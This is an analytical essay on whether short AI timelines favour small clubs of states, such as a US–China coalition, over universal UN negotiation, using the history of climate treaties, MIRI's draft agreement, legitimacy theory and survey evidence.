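# Whether short AI timelines favor small clubs over slow universal negotiation

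## Background: climate talks, clubs and the pace of AI

The few states that host the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems could agree on international rules among themselves, or every state could negotiate the rules together, usually at the United Nations. People who expect AI to overtake human experts within a few years often prefer the small group, because they think worldwide talks would finish too late. They usually cite climate talks as evidence. Governments signed a framework convention on climate change at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, and it took them until 2015, 23 years later, to reach the Paris Agreement, under which nearly every country pledges to limit its emissions.

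The comparison between AI and climate change has some basis. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, points out that both problems call for worldwide coordination, involve long-term risks and set immediate economic interests against collective safety. Writers who accept the comparison draw different lessons from it. Perlo (2025), in *After Paris*, notes that the Paris Agreement took 21 annual UN climate conferences and concludes that AI policymakers do not have time to take the same route. Palacio (2026), a former foreign minister of Spain, treats the agreement as a model in *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*. She wants broad participation and commitments that states regularly update, with testing and verification borrowed from nuclear treaties.

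Greenhouse gases come from every economy, while a few countries, mainly the United States and China, control the computing power behind the best AI. Perlo doubts that India, Russia or Brazil will ever matter as much to AI as they do to emissions. If Perlo is right, an AI agreement might need the consent of fewer states than a climate agreement does. But Perlo also sees a harsher national security rivalry in AI than in climate, which could make that consent harder to get.

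### The main terms

A club is a small group of states that makes rules among its members and decides who may join. Political scientists call this way of making agreements minilateralism. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the postwar trade pact, began as a club of 23 countries. Researchers have not agreed on how small a club should be. Falkner (2015), in *A minilateral solution for global climate change?*, found proposals for climate clubs of about twenty states, eight states, and just two, the United States and China. Hovi, Sprinz and colleagues (2016), in *Climate change mitigation*, count as a club any group that starts with fewer members than the UN climate convention. That definition would include a group of 150 states, so it is too loose for an argument about the advantages of small groups.

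Universal negotiation means talks open to every state, usually under the United Nations. For example, any member of the UN or its specialized agencies could take part in the committee that wrote the 1992 climate convention. Universal talks can coexist with clubs. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposals for AI, notes that the climate regime contains both UN treaties and minilateral groups. A club's agreement can also become universal. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* proposes that a core group of states could adopt a protocol first, and that the protocol would eventually apply to everyone.

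Under a consensus rule, a meeting adopts a text only if no state formally objects. According to UNFCCC's *Guide for Presiding Officers* (2017), a handbook from the UN climate secretariat, a state can record its disagreement with parts of a text without breaking the consensus. The chair also has some discretion. Depledge (2024), in *The challenge of consensus decision-making in UN climate negotiations*, recounts that six countries blocked the adoption of the Copenhagen accord in 2009, while a year later in Cancún the conference president overruled Bolivia and declared the text adopted.

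Worldwide talks do not have to require consensus. Depledge notes that most other environmental treaties allow a majority vote when consensus fails, but the climate parties have never agreed on such a clause, so consensus applies by default. Objections to the consensus rule are therefore not necessarily objections to including many states.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the newest models behind ChatGPT. This year's frontier model will soon be an ordinary one, which matters for treaty drafting. Palacio wants a treaty to supply an agreed definition, among other things.

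People with short timelines believe that AI able to outperform top human experts at most tasks will arrive within a few years. A Fortune commentary (2026), for instance, cites estimates that systems more capable than humans across most domains could arrive as early as 2030. Schoemaker (2026) objects in *The Politics of Inevitability* that the case for radical action on AI often assumes a single contestable forecast.

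The window is the time left in which an agreement could still change how the most powerful AI is developed. It may end before such AI arrives. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal for a worldwide halt, warns that some developments in AI would make robust monitoring and verification impossible. After that, a halt could not be verified even if every government wanted one. A forecast of when AI will surpass experts therefore does not by itself give the deadline for diplomats.

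### The climate talks from Rio to Paris

A treaty goes through three stages, and each can cause delay. First, negotiators agree on a text, which a conference adopts. Governments then ratify the treaty, meaning each completes its domestic approval and formally accepts it, and the treaty enters into force once enough of them have ratified. Its obligations bind the members only from that point, and the members still have to carry them out.

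The first round of climate talks was quick. The UN General Assembly set up a negotiating committee in December 1990 and told it to finish before the Rio summit. As the UN Audiovisual Library of International Law's *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* records, the committee first met on 4 February 1991 and adopted the convention on 9 May 1992. By the end of the summit in June, 154 states had signed it. The convention entered into force on 21 March 1994 and now has 198 parties, including the European Union. It contained no binding targets for cutting emissions, which helps explain why so many governments could accept it so soon.

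In Berlin in April 1995, the parties opened talks on numerical targets. *Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* describes a working group's eight sessions leading up to the Kyoto conference, where the 158 participating parties adopted the protocol on 11 December 1997. The United States never ratified the protocol and renounced it in March 2001. The other governments didn't settle the detailed rules until October 2001, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *UN Climate Talks*. Ratification was slow, and the protocol entered into force only on 16 February 2005.

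Carrying out the protocol took longer still. UNFCCC's *The Kyoto Protocol* lists 192 parties, but only 37 industrialized countries and the European Union had targets. The first targets covered 2008 to 2012, so the countries bound by them had a decade after the text was adopted before they had to start complying. Governments adopted a second round of targets, for 2013 to 2020, in the Doha Amendment of December 2012, but the amendment entered into force only on 31 December 2020, the last day of that period.

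A conference in Bali in December 2007 set 2009 as the deadline for a new agreement. The result was the Copenhagen Accord of 18 December 2009, a short political statement that leaders of the main emitting countries worked out among themselves at the end of the Copenhagen conference. The full conference only "took note" of it. UNFCCC's *Information provided by Parties to the Convention relating to the Copenhagen Accord* lists 114 parties that agreed to it at first and 27 that asked to be added later, 141 in total. Because the accord was not a treaty, it required no ratification and never entered into force.

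The negotiations that led to the Paris Agreement began with a decision at Durban in December 2011. Governments adopted the agreement on 12 December 2015. To take effect, it needed ratification by at least 55 parties that together produced at least 55 percent of global emissions, a threshold it reached in under ten months. It entered into force on 4 November 2016, and UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement* page now lists 194 parties.

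| Text | Opening of talks to final text | Adoption to entry into force | Parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework convention, 1992 | 15 months | 22 months | 198 |
| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | 32 months | 7 years 2 months | 192 |
| Copenhagen Accord, 2009 | 24 months | Not a treaty | 141 listed |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | 4 years | 11 months | 194 |

The three rounds of negotiation after Rio took up a little under nine of the 23 years (about 104 months in total). Countries spent much of the remaining time ratifying Kyoto, settling its rules and waiting for its first targets to begin.

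A club would still face some of these delays. It could require fewer ratifications than a worldwide treaty, but each member's legislature would take as long as before. If its members skipped ratification, as the Copenhagen leaders did, they would have a political promise instead of a treaty. Kyoto took more than seven years to enter into force and Paris took eleven months, but both came out of universal talks, so the number of negotiators does not explain the difference.

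Fast ratification has not led to full compliance either. *UN projections say world is losing ground* (Borenstein, 2026) reports that the UN Environment Programme's latest estimates are 2.6°C of warming by 2100 if countries keep the promises in their climate plans and 2.8°C if they continue on their current path. Even the lower estimate is far above the Paris Agreement's 1.5°C limit.

### Speed, reach and durability

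An agreement can be judged by how fast states can agree on its text, whether the text binds the states that matter, and whether it lasts. It can do well on one of these and badly on another, but people who argue from the climate talks often group all three under the complaint "too slow."

Speed is the easiest feature of an agreement to measure and probably the easiest to overrate, because a signing date means little unless we know what the signatories have to do. Negotiators took fifteen months to agree on the 1992 climate convention, which set no binding targets. They reached the Copenhagen Accord at the end of a two-week conference, and it wasn't binding on anyone.

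A climate agreement needs the large emitters, and Kyoto missed most of them. Hovi and colleagues put the countries with binding targets at around 20 percent of global emissions. Nearly every country joined the Paris Agreement, but the cuts they pledge under it are not legally binding. Fewer states matter for frontier AI. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a study for the London institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) place the United States and China far ahead of the rest of the world. An AI agreement without either of them would leave much of frontier AI uncovered, however many other states signed.

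An agreement is durable if it stays in force, its members obey it and it survives changes of government. Wide membership does not guarantee any of these. The United States left the Paris Agreement on 27 January 2026 (United Nations, *United States of America*, 2025) and will leave the 1992 convention on 27 February 2027 (United Nations, *United States of America*, 2026). No other country has said it wants to leave the convention, according to Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean*. The convention has thus kept almost all its members for more than three decades, but it is losing one of the largest emitters.

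### Three positions

Supporters of clubs argue that if timelines are short, only a few capable states can reach an agreement in time, and other countries can join later. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* takes this view and predicts that a coalition led by the United States and China would be enough to bring in other potential AI developers or suppress their work.

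Critics concerned with legitimacy reply that states left out of a hurried deal will have little reason to accept it, and that a deal without wide acceptance will not last. Palacio argues that legitimacy depends on giving frontier states, middle powers and developing economies all a voice. An essay from the National University of Singapore (NUS) warns that many states will otherwise adopt rules they did not help make.

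Another reply is that the climate talks were slow because governments disagreed over who should bear the costs and who should get the gains, not because too many of them took part. Falkner argues that a club of the major emitters would therefore run into the same obstacles as the UN talks, and Wilkinson and colleagues find a comparable clash of interests among the main players in AI.

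## The case for small clubs when time is short

The argument from speed has five premises:

1. The window is short.
2. Universal negotiation would outlast the window.
3. A few states control most frontier AI.
4. Those few states can reach an agreement before the window closes.
5. A partial agreement in time is worth more than a full agreement that comes too late.

If all five are true, the few states should negotiate first and let the others join later.

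Evidence could disprove any of the claims about how long the window lasts, how long universal talks take, who controls frontier AI and how fast a small group can agree. For the last claim to support small clubs, a few states must be able to agree within the window. People often claim only that a few states can agree sooner than all states could, which isn't enough. If the window is five years, two states that need ten years will miss it, even if 193 states would have needed twenty.

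Preferring a partial agreement to a late one is partly a value judgment about how much fairness and coverage to give up for an earlier date. According to Carnegie Council's *Is Multilateralism Dead* (2013), supporters of small groups in the climate debate openly accepted that loss and held that an undemocratic deal was better than no deal.

The preference also depends on facts about how likely each agreement is to be ready in time and how much good it would do. Let *p* be that probability and *v* that good for a club agreement, and let *q* and *w* be the same quantities for a universal one. If late agreements are worthless, the club has the higher expected value when *pv* > *qw*. For example, a club agreement that would do half as much good as a universal one has to be more than twice as likely to be ready in time.

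A climate treaty that comes ten years late still prevents some warming, but an AI agreement could lose nearly all its value if it came too late for governments to verify it. Preferring a partial agreement in time is therefore easier to defend for AI than it was for climate change.

Clubs and universal talks can run side by side, but the argument also assumes that governments have to choose between them. The order matters only if the two compete for the same leaders' attention or if one would damage the other.

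### Where the idea came from

The preference for small groups predates concerns about AI. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that larger groups are worse at supplying goods that all their members share, because each member can enjoy what the others provide. Falkner describes how critics of the UN climate talks use Olson's rule to explain why the talks failed. But the rule is about how much members contribute, and a small group could still take years to agree on generous contributions.

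*New Multilateralism* (2021) credits the political economist Miles Kahler with coining the word "minilateralism" in 1992. Kahler's article *Multilateralism with small and large numbers* (1992) describes how the United States after 1945 favored institutions that less powerful and less wealthy states could hope to join. Falkner quotes Kahler's definition of minilateralism as governance "through great power collaboration." A group of small countries with similar views would not count as minilateral in that original sense.

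The journalist Moisés Naím popularized the idea in *Minilateralism*, a 2009 essay for *Foreign Policy*. He proposed inviting the smallest number of countries that could have the largest effect on a problem, which he called the "magic number." For climate change it was about 20, because the 20 largest polluters produced 75 percent of greenhouse gas emissions. For nuclear proliferation it was 21. Under his proposal, any other country could join later if it accepted the founders' rules. The same method might give a number as low as two for frontier AI.

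David Victor, a political scientist, recommended clubs for a somewhat different reason. In *The Case for Climate Clubs*, he argued that small groups would reduce the effort and complexity of making deals, and that clubs should be designed to grow easily. But in *Global Warming Gridlock*, he blamed the deadlock on talks that had lost touch with what countries were willing and able to do at home. A UC San Diego account of that book explains that more demanding policy changes make small groups more necessary, and warns that the approach will not be "easy, fast, or cheap." Less effort should mean less time for the same task, but Victor expected clubs to attempt harder bargains, which would use up some of the time they saved.

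### Why fewer parties should bargain faster

Negotiators first have to find out what each government wants and what it will refuse. In *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, an essay on how states cooperate without a world government, Oye (1985) argues that this gets harder as the number of players rises. Oye compares the Cuban missile crisis, in which two governments had to find a common interest, with the crisis of 1914, in which even identifying the governments that mattered was much harder.

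Negotiators then have to trade concessions. A government that dislikes one clause may accept it in return for a concession elsewhere, which may upset a third government. In a small group, Falkner notes, negotiators need fewer of these side deals and can target them better. This helped the early rounds of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, where the small number of countries kept the exchange of tariff cuts fairly simple.

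The number of possible side deals grows faster than the number of states, because any two states could make one. A negotiation among *n* states contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Two states form one pair, 20 states form 190, and the 193 members of the United Nations form 18,528, almost a hundred times as many as 20 states do.

These counts overstate the difference, because states often negotiate in blocs. In the climate talks, the European Union bargains as one party, and many developing countries coordinate through the Group of 77. If 193 states formed ten blocs, the main talks would have 45 pairs, fewer than in a club of 20 states acting separately. Reaching agreement within the blocs, each with 19 or 20 states, would add 1,767 pairs, for a total of 1,812, about a tenth of the original figure. Even this probably exaggerates the delay, since the blocs can hold their internal talks at the same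 time. The number of pairs is also a rough guide to delay because many pairs have nothing to argue about, and disagreement between just two states, such as the United States and China, can hold up the whole negotiation.

Privacy is another advantage of small groups. Falkner argues that negotiators behind closed doors build trust more easily and are less tempted to perform for an audience at home. In the early trade rounds, privacy also limited the influence of protectionist industries. An AI agreement might require governments to reveal where their data centers are and how much computing power they hold, which they would presumably rather tell one rival than the whole world.

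Under a consensus rule, any state can block a text, so agreement is harder to reach in a larger group. Suppose each state independently has a 99 percent chance of accepting a text. The chance that every state accepts it is then 98 percent for two states, 82 percent for 20, and 14 percent for 193. Assuming independence understates the large group's chances, because members of a bloc tend to accept or reject a text together. A conference could also vote instead of requiring consensus.

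A small club's chance of success depends heavily on who its members are. If the United States and China each independently have a 50 percent chance of accepting limits on their AI industries, a club of just those two has a one in four chance of succeeding. Leaving out the other 191 states removes their possible objections, but it doesn't make the two states that matter most any more likely to accept.

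Oye identifies two further problems that large groups have in keeping an agreement. With more members, there is a higher chance that one of them will cheat or misread the others. Cheating is also harder to punish, because retaliation against one member can hurt all of them. These problems could also slow the talks, since governments may hesitate to sign an agreement they cannot enforce. Institutions can reduce these problems. During the Cold War, Japan and the members of NATO used a committee to maintain a list of goods that none of them would sell to the Soviet Union, so everyone knew what would count as cheating.

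Short timelines weaken one of the incentives that hold small groups together. In Oye's account, two rivals can keep a bargain because they expect to deal with each other again and would lose future cooperation if they cheated. A government that expects the first superintelligent AI to settle the rivalry for good has less future cooperation to lose. Rivals in that position would need strong verification before they could trust each other, and verification takes time to negotiate.

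### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of very advanced AI, published a proposed treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would stop work toward AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until developers could build it safely.

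The draft would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a limit slightly below what some near-frontier models needed in 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would require approval and monitoring. Members would have 120 days after the agreement takes effect to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth) into declared and monitored sites. The draft would also restrict research into more efficient training methods.

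MIRI's researchers argue that both leading powers are necessary, based on rough estimates of how soon others would catch up. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. On these figures, a two-country agreement would provide several times as much delay as an American pause, but a halt lasting decades would need nearly every country to take part. The draft agreement therefore starts with two countries and aims for worldwide membership. It would attract other states with access to AI infrastructure and security benefits, and use sanctions if those fail.

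The same document explains why each year of delay would make an agreement harder to verify. Better algorithms have been cutting the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year. To give the same assurance, inspectors would have to monitor clusters a third as large every year. The limit of 16 chips would fall to about five after one year, about two after two years, and less than one after three, when inspectors would have to track individual chips. The research restrictions are meant to stop this trend, but they can do so only after governments adopt them.

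An Executive Council would govern the coalition, with the United States and China as its only initial members. Both would have to consent to any new policy, and either could veto decisions by the technical body that runs the agreement day to day. Other countries could recommend amendments, but the Council could ignore their recommendations. Amendments would take effect as soon as the Council's members agreed.

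MIRI says it chose this design because an agreement is most responsive and flexible when few parties have to approve changes to it. This is a strong argument about revising an existing agreement, but it doesn't show that two countries will reach one quickly. The Doha Amendment to the Kyoto Protocol took eight years to enter into force, and an AI treaty with the same procedure would be out of date long before its first revision took effect.

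The draft would also let the technical body's director change a training limit immediately if waiting would create a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. The design is quick only while the two governments cooperate, because either could block every update.

The draft offers less support for the idea that the two governments could agree soon. MIRI's researchers acknowledge that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to accept a halt. They sketch one possible gradual route, in which the two leaders issue a joint declaration, set up secure communication channels and exchange confidential information before negotiating limits. They also mention that the 1991 START treaty on nuclear weapons followed nine years of intermittent talks between just two countries.

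MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) explains why rivals might move fast. The essay compares the proposed agreement to wartime alliances between enemies, such as the Western powers and the Soviet Union against Nazi Germany, who cooperated because a common threat had become more urgent than their old quarrel. MIRI argues that the American and Chinese governments would have the same reason to cooperate if they came to see superintelligence as a threat to them both.

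The historical examples only partly fit the speed argument. By the essay's count, the Allies in the Second World War included more than 40 countries, and the coalition against the Islamic State had more than 80 partners. A shared danger brought these rivals together, and small numbers had little to do with it. The danger was also obvious. Churchill embraced the Soviet Union as an ally after Germany had invaded it. MIRI concedes that the threat from superintelligence is not yet that clear and hopes it will become so. If it becomes clear only when little time remains, even two highly motivated governments may be unable to set up inspections soon enough.

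### Other AI proposals for starting small

Others besides MIRI give priority to the two leading powers. *International Agreements on AI Safety* notes that some proposals treat an agreement between two states as more feasible in the short term than a treaty among many. The campaign group PauseAI, for example, wants the United States and China first and the European Union next. The same review describes researchers who doubt that any formal agreement is feasible soon, because the major powers are competing and negotiation and ratification are slow. They agree that time is a constraint, but they don't think a smaller treaty would solve the problem. They would instead strengthen existing bodies and use nonbinding declarations.

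In the National University of Singapore essay *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, Chesterman and Hall (2026) propose an international AI agency that would gather evidence, support common standards for safety tests and incident reports, and help governments learn to regulate. They argue that the agency need not begin with a universal treaty, because "waiting for unanimity would mean paralysis." A coalition of committed states could begin the work with scientific institutions, civil society groups and responsible companies.

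Chesterman and Hall call the United States and China indispensable in the long run but do not want either to delay the start. They would begin with a coalition of countries such as the United Kingdom, France, India, Japan, Singapore and the Gulf states. They also defend the UN's new dialogue on AI, where every country has a seat, and criticize a proposal by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that called for a forum led by the United States and did not mention the UN. Their coalition is a way to start an inclusive institution without waiting for the slowest member, rather than a closed club.

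### Clubs of rivals and clubs of the like-minded

A club of rivals includes both the United States and China, while a club of like-minded states lacks at least one of them, either by design or because that country declines to join. Since both clubs are small, either can look like an answer to slow universal talks, but the argument from speed supports them in different ways.

| | Club of rivals | Club of the like-minded |
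|---|---|---|
| Example | MIRI's draft agreement | Chesterman and Hall's founding coalition |
| Control of frontier AI | Covers both leading powers | Misses at least one leading power |
| Chance of early agreement | Depends on two governments that distrust each other | Better, because members already want similar rules |
| Delay from a halt, on MIRI's estimates | A couple of years, or longer if others join | About six months if the United States joins but China does not |

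A club of rival states fits the premise that a few states control most frontier AI, but its members may not agree in time. Like-minded states can probably agree sooner, but they cannot bind any leading power that stays outside their club. Falkner found the same trade-off in climate policy, where a club of willing states could agree more easily than a club of all the major emitters but would cover fewer emissions.

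Naím's and Victor's approaches lead to different clubs. Naím selects members by their effect on the problem, so an AI club would have to include both leading powers. Victor emphasizes what governments are willing and able to carry out, which favors starting with states that already want to act.

Whether to start with a small club depends on what the agreement is supposed to do. Like-minded states can start sharing incident reports or developing common safety tests without China or the United States, and their work is useful even if nobody else joins. Speed is a fairly convincing reason to use a small club for these tasks, because the members give up little by starting early. But one capable developer outside the agreement could undo a halt, so an early deal among like-minded states would achieve little unless the missing power joined in time.

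The members could try to slow that power down in the meantime. MIRI's draft relies on export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment to restrain countries outside the agreement, but it assumes that the United States and China would jointly enforce those controls against states with weaker AI industries. A club without China would have to use them against a country that already has frontier developers, and a club without the United States would be even less likely to make them work.

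## The reply that rushed club deals lack legitimacy and durability

A club that wanted to halt frontier AI would have to impose its rules on countries that had no part in writing them. Critics expect many of those countries to resist and a rushed deal to collapse later. Both predictions depend on whether people accept the deal as legitimate, which they might do for two reasons.

Input legitimacy is acceptance based on who took part in making a rule and how, while output legitimacy is acceptance based on how well the rule solves the problem. A worldwide treaty that took twenty years and changed nothing could have high input legitimacy but little output legitimacy. Falkner argues that the UN climate regime has favored input legitimacy since the early 1990s. According to Euronews (2024), the regime's consensus rule gives a small island state the same voting power as a superpower, at least in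 theory. Supporters of clubs hope instead that people will accept a rule because it works.

A hurried AI club would start with little legitimacy of either kind. Its founders would have no time to consult most other countries, and they could not yet show that their rules worked. They might never be able to, because a successful halt would leave people wondering whether the danger had been real.

### Fairness and obedience

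Critics of clubs argue on moral grounds that people whom a rule binds or harms should have a say in it. They also make the practical argument that outsiders will not obey rules they reject. Either claim can be true without the other. A weak country may obey a deal that wrongs it, and a strong country may wreck a deal even if it has no moral grievance.

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) draws a similar distinction. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, and in the sociological sense if people widely believe it has that right. The moral claim against clubs is about normative legitimacy, and the practical claim is about sociological legitimacy.

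Buchanan and Keohane only partly support the critics of clubs. They reject the view that a global institution needs every state's consent, because that would give tyrannies a veto. They also think powerful states are generally less of a threat to weak ones inside an institution than when acting outside any rules. But they presume that an institution is illegitimate unless it has the ongoing consent of democratic states that respect their citizens' rights, though not necessarily of every such state. If the United States and China imposed MIRI's draft on most of the world's other democracies without their consent, their coalition would fail this test.

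Supporters of clubs answer that failing to act in time also harms excluded countries. Jordan Ryan, a critic of clubs who writes for the Toda Peace Institute, provides some of the evidence for this in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (2026), which points out that many developing countries are among the most exposed to biological and cyber risks from advanced AI. Their hospitals have little spare capacity and their infrastructure has weak cyber defenses. A quick agreement that kept dangerous models off the market would protect these countries even if they had no part in negotiating it.

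That answer justifies acting quickly but leaves open who may use the best permitted models, who pays for inspections and who shares in the benefits. Ryan is responding to a proposal by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, for a coalition of democracies that would coordinate regulation and share advanced chips among trusted partners. Ryan says the proposal mentions the developing world once, as a recipient of benefits that the coalition might choose to distribute.

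Having a seat at the UN climate talks has helped vulnerable countries. *The power of the process*, an essay from the International Institute for Environment and Development, credits the talks with the fund for countries that suffer climate damage. It also says that the least developed countries proposed tripling the money for adaptation and that other groups then took up the idea. Two governments racing to limit AI could consult such countries without giving them a veto, but a deadline makes consultation easy to cut.

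### Four ways a deal could fail

Buchanan and Keohane argue that states' support for an institution may be more stable when it rests on moral reasons rather than on self-interest or fear, because interests change and threats lose credibility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy*, the sociologist Max Weber similarly held that faith in a social order produces more stable behavior than self-interest or habit does. These arguments are general and don't show how exclusion would damage an AI deal.

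**Outsiders may refuse to comply.** Falkner recounts that the United States, China and India challenged the European Union's plan to put all international airlines into its carbon trading scheme. In *Climate clubs*, Falkner, Nasiritousi and Reischl (2021) expect high carbon tariffs from an American and European club to provoke retaliation or lawsuits more often than they attract new members. The outsiders in these examples also had money at stake and might have disliked the same rules if the UN had proposed them, so it is hard to tell how much of their resistance came from being left out.

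For AI, refusing to comply would often mean refusing inspectors. Ryan argues that verification requires visibility wherever the risks are, including in countries the coalition does not trust. The sanctions and chip controls in MIRI's draft might work on a small country that depends on imports, but the club would have to keep up the pressure for as long as the halt lasted. Wide participation would not guarantee inspections either. Ryan acknowledges that in 2001 the United States abandoned a decade of work on verifying the ban on biological weapons, and concludes that governments should start designing AI verification early.

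**Outsiders may host what the club restricts.** *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review essay on AI governance, suggests that effectiveness is perhaps the strongest argument for a global regime, since bad actors can move or hide their location. This danger is currently limited for hardware, because a club of the United States and China would cover most of the hardware.

But Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) recommends that other countries pool their computing power, and cites programs in Europe, Brazil and Africa. If the computing power needed for a given ability keeps falling as fast as MIRI estimates, a cluster that is harmless today could become dangerous within a few years. Researchers can also move more easily than data centers, so if the United States and China banned work on more efficient training methods, a country outside the agreement could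 try to hire the researchers who had done it. A club can reduce these risks by recruiting the countries likely to host such clusters or researchers early, but then it has to negotiate with them.

**Outsiders may form a rival club.** Some people Falkner and colleagues interviewed worried that climate clubs would lead countries to join rival groups. The danger seems greatest for a club like Amodei's, which would restrict adversaries' access to technology and so give them a reason to organize. The United States and China already lead separate groupings. The danger is much smaller for a club that includes both leading powers, because a rival group would have few advanced chips. The legitimacy critique is therefore stronger against clubs that exclude adversaries, which are easier to set up.

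**A later government may leave.** The risk comes from legislators and voters inside the club whom the leaders did not consult. Falkner and colleagues judge that binding sanctions shared by the United States and the European Union would need strong legislation on both sides and a bilateral treaty, which would be hard to achieve in a polarized United States. Leaders in a hurry could sign a political commitment instead, but their successors could drop it just as quickly. The Major Economies Forum, a climate club of 17 members launched in 2009, fell dormant during Donald Trump's first presidency. It had never agreed on emission cuts, so abandoning it had few consequences, and its dormancy is only weak evidence about what would happen to a binding treaty.

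The risk that a new government will abandon the deal comes more from haste than from small membership. A universal agreement that skipped domestic debate would face the same risk, and wide membership did not keep the United States in the Paris Agreement. A club whose legislatures debated the text for a year might last longer than a worldwide declaration that no legislature had discussed.

If a club deal is less durable than a universal one, it has to be more likely to be ready in time to be worth as much. Suppose that late agreements are worthless and that both deals would do equal good in each year they last. A club deal with a 20 percent chance of collapsing each year would last five years on average, and a universal deal with a 5 percent chance would last 20. The club deal would then have to be four times as likely to be ready in time to have the same expected value.

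The rates are made up, and the result also depends on what the deal is for. Suppose it only has to last three years, perhaps while governments build a verification system. The club deal then has a 51 percent chance of lasting long enough and the universal deal has an 86 percent chance, so the club deal needs to be only about 1.7 times as likely to be ready to match it. The durability objection is therefore much stronger against a club deal meant to hold AI back for decades than against one meant to buy a little time.

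### What negotiators and the public think of clubs

Mattias Hjerpe and Naghmeh Nasiritousi asked 1,500 participants at the UN climate conferences in Warsaw and Lima which forums outside the UN climate convention were important for tackling climate change, and 922 answered. ScienceNordic's *Is the UN too slow to tackle climate change?* reports that UN-led multilateral forums were the most popular answer, with support from 43 percent of government representatives and 32 percent of NGO representatives.

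Respondents could name any forum, so those who did not name a UN forum had not necessarily rejected the UN. They did not agree on a clear alternative. Government respondents from North America and Europe were more likely to favor small groups such as the G7 or G20, whose members include their own countries or their neighbors. Harriet Bulkeley, a geographer at Durham University, noted that people who attend UN meetings can be expected to support them, and wanted someone to ask the same question elsewhere. The survey is more than a decade old and predates the Paris Agreement.

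Falkner and colleagues interviewed 24 diplomats, policymakers, academics and officials in 2020. Seventeen were unfamiliar with the idea of a climate club, so the interviewers described a strict version with sanctions before asking again. Some liked the thought of avoiding the consensus rule, and one called a small group responsible for 80 percent of emissions "a great idea." Others feared that a strict club would distract from the UN talks or encourage protectionism. The researchers conclude that climate clubs have a legitimacy deficit. The interviews were exploratory, and the reactions might have been milder if the interviewers had described a looser club.

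Negotiators may care more about having a seat than having a veto. Linköping University (2026) described a survey experiment with government delegates and observers who had attended the 2024 climate conference in Baku. One option they supported was to keep consensus for the most important issues and vote on the rest, which would speed up universal talks without excluding anyone. But the abstract of the study, *Reform preferences of key actors in the UNFCCC process*, ranks changes to the consensus rule below better transparency and implementation.

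Domestic opinion affects the risk that a later government will leave a club. Gampfer (2016), in *Minilateralism or the UNFCCC?*, measured public support for agreements with a conjoint experiment on nationally representative samples in the United States and India. Respondents judged hypothetical agreements whose features varied at random, so the study could estimate each feature's effect. Small clubs as such tended to receive low support, but support rose with certain designs, especially those that combined benefits reserved for members with sanctions against nonmembers.

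Gampfer finds that sanctions make a club more popular at home, but Falkner and colleagues expect outsiders to retaliate against them. Sanctions might therefore strengthen a club's domestic support while weakening its acceptance abroad.

Other evidence suggests that the public cares whether a policy has enough partners to work. In *Improving public support for climate action through multilateralism*, Bechtel, Scheve and van Lieshout (2022) surveyed 6,000 people in France, Germany and the United Kingdom. They found that 53 percent approved of a carbon tax if their own country would adopt it alone, and 59 percent approved if "other major economies" would adopt one too. Joint action also made people more likely to believe that the costs would be shared fairly.

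These partners were major economies, so a club could plausibly have provided the same gain. But the gain almost disappeared when Bechtel and colleagues told respondents that experts expected the tax to prevent only a few of the harms of climate change. The researchers did not mention any excluded countries, so their experiment cannot show whether voters would mind leaving some out.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg 2026) reports a conjoint experiment conducted in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents compared AI governance proposals that favored innovation or safety, government or company control, and national or international rules. Overall, they preferred international rules to national ones by only around 3 percentage points, compared with 12 points for safety over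 innovation. The preference for international rules was stronger for military AI than for AI in policing or the workplace.

Opinion differed in the two leading powers, where Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference. A treaty between the two governments would therefore start without much public demand for international rules in either country. Lundgren and Tallberg did not ask whether people would rather have a club or a universal agreement, so their result is not evidence of support for the UN. The practical claim depends most on whether excluded governments obey a club's rules, which none of these surveys and experiments measured.

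### Small groups that represent outsiders

The political scientist Robyn Eckersley tried to keep the advantages of a small group while giving outsiders a voice. Fair Observer's *Rethinking the Global Environment Forum* (2012) explains her distinction between exclusive minilateralism, in which a few powers make a deal without other states, and inclusive minilateralism, in which a small group represents the wider world. She proposed a Climate Council whose members would be the most capable, most responsible and most vulnerable.

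One version of the council had twelve seats. Nine would go to the United States, the European Union, Japan, Russia, China, India, Brazil, South Korea and Mexico. The other three would go to the African Union, the small island states and the least developed countries. The members would represent about 70 percent of both carbon emissions and world population. The council would draft resolutions and then ask all other countries to support them.

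Falkner doubts that such a council would break a deadlock. If it included the victims of climate change as well as the main polluters, the disputes of the UN talks would continue there, and the full conference would still have to approve the result. He concludes that the conflict between input and output legitimacy cannot be entirely resolved. The need for worldwide approval is a particular problem for a hurried AI agreement, because approval could take up much of the time the council had saved. The founders could apply the rules provisionally while they waited, but outsiders would then be approving something already in force.

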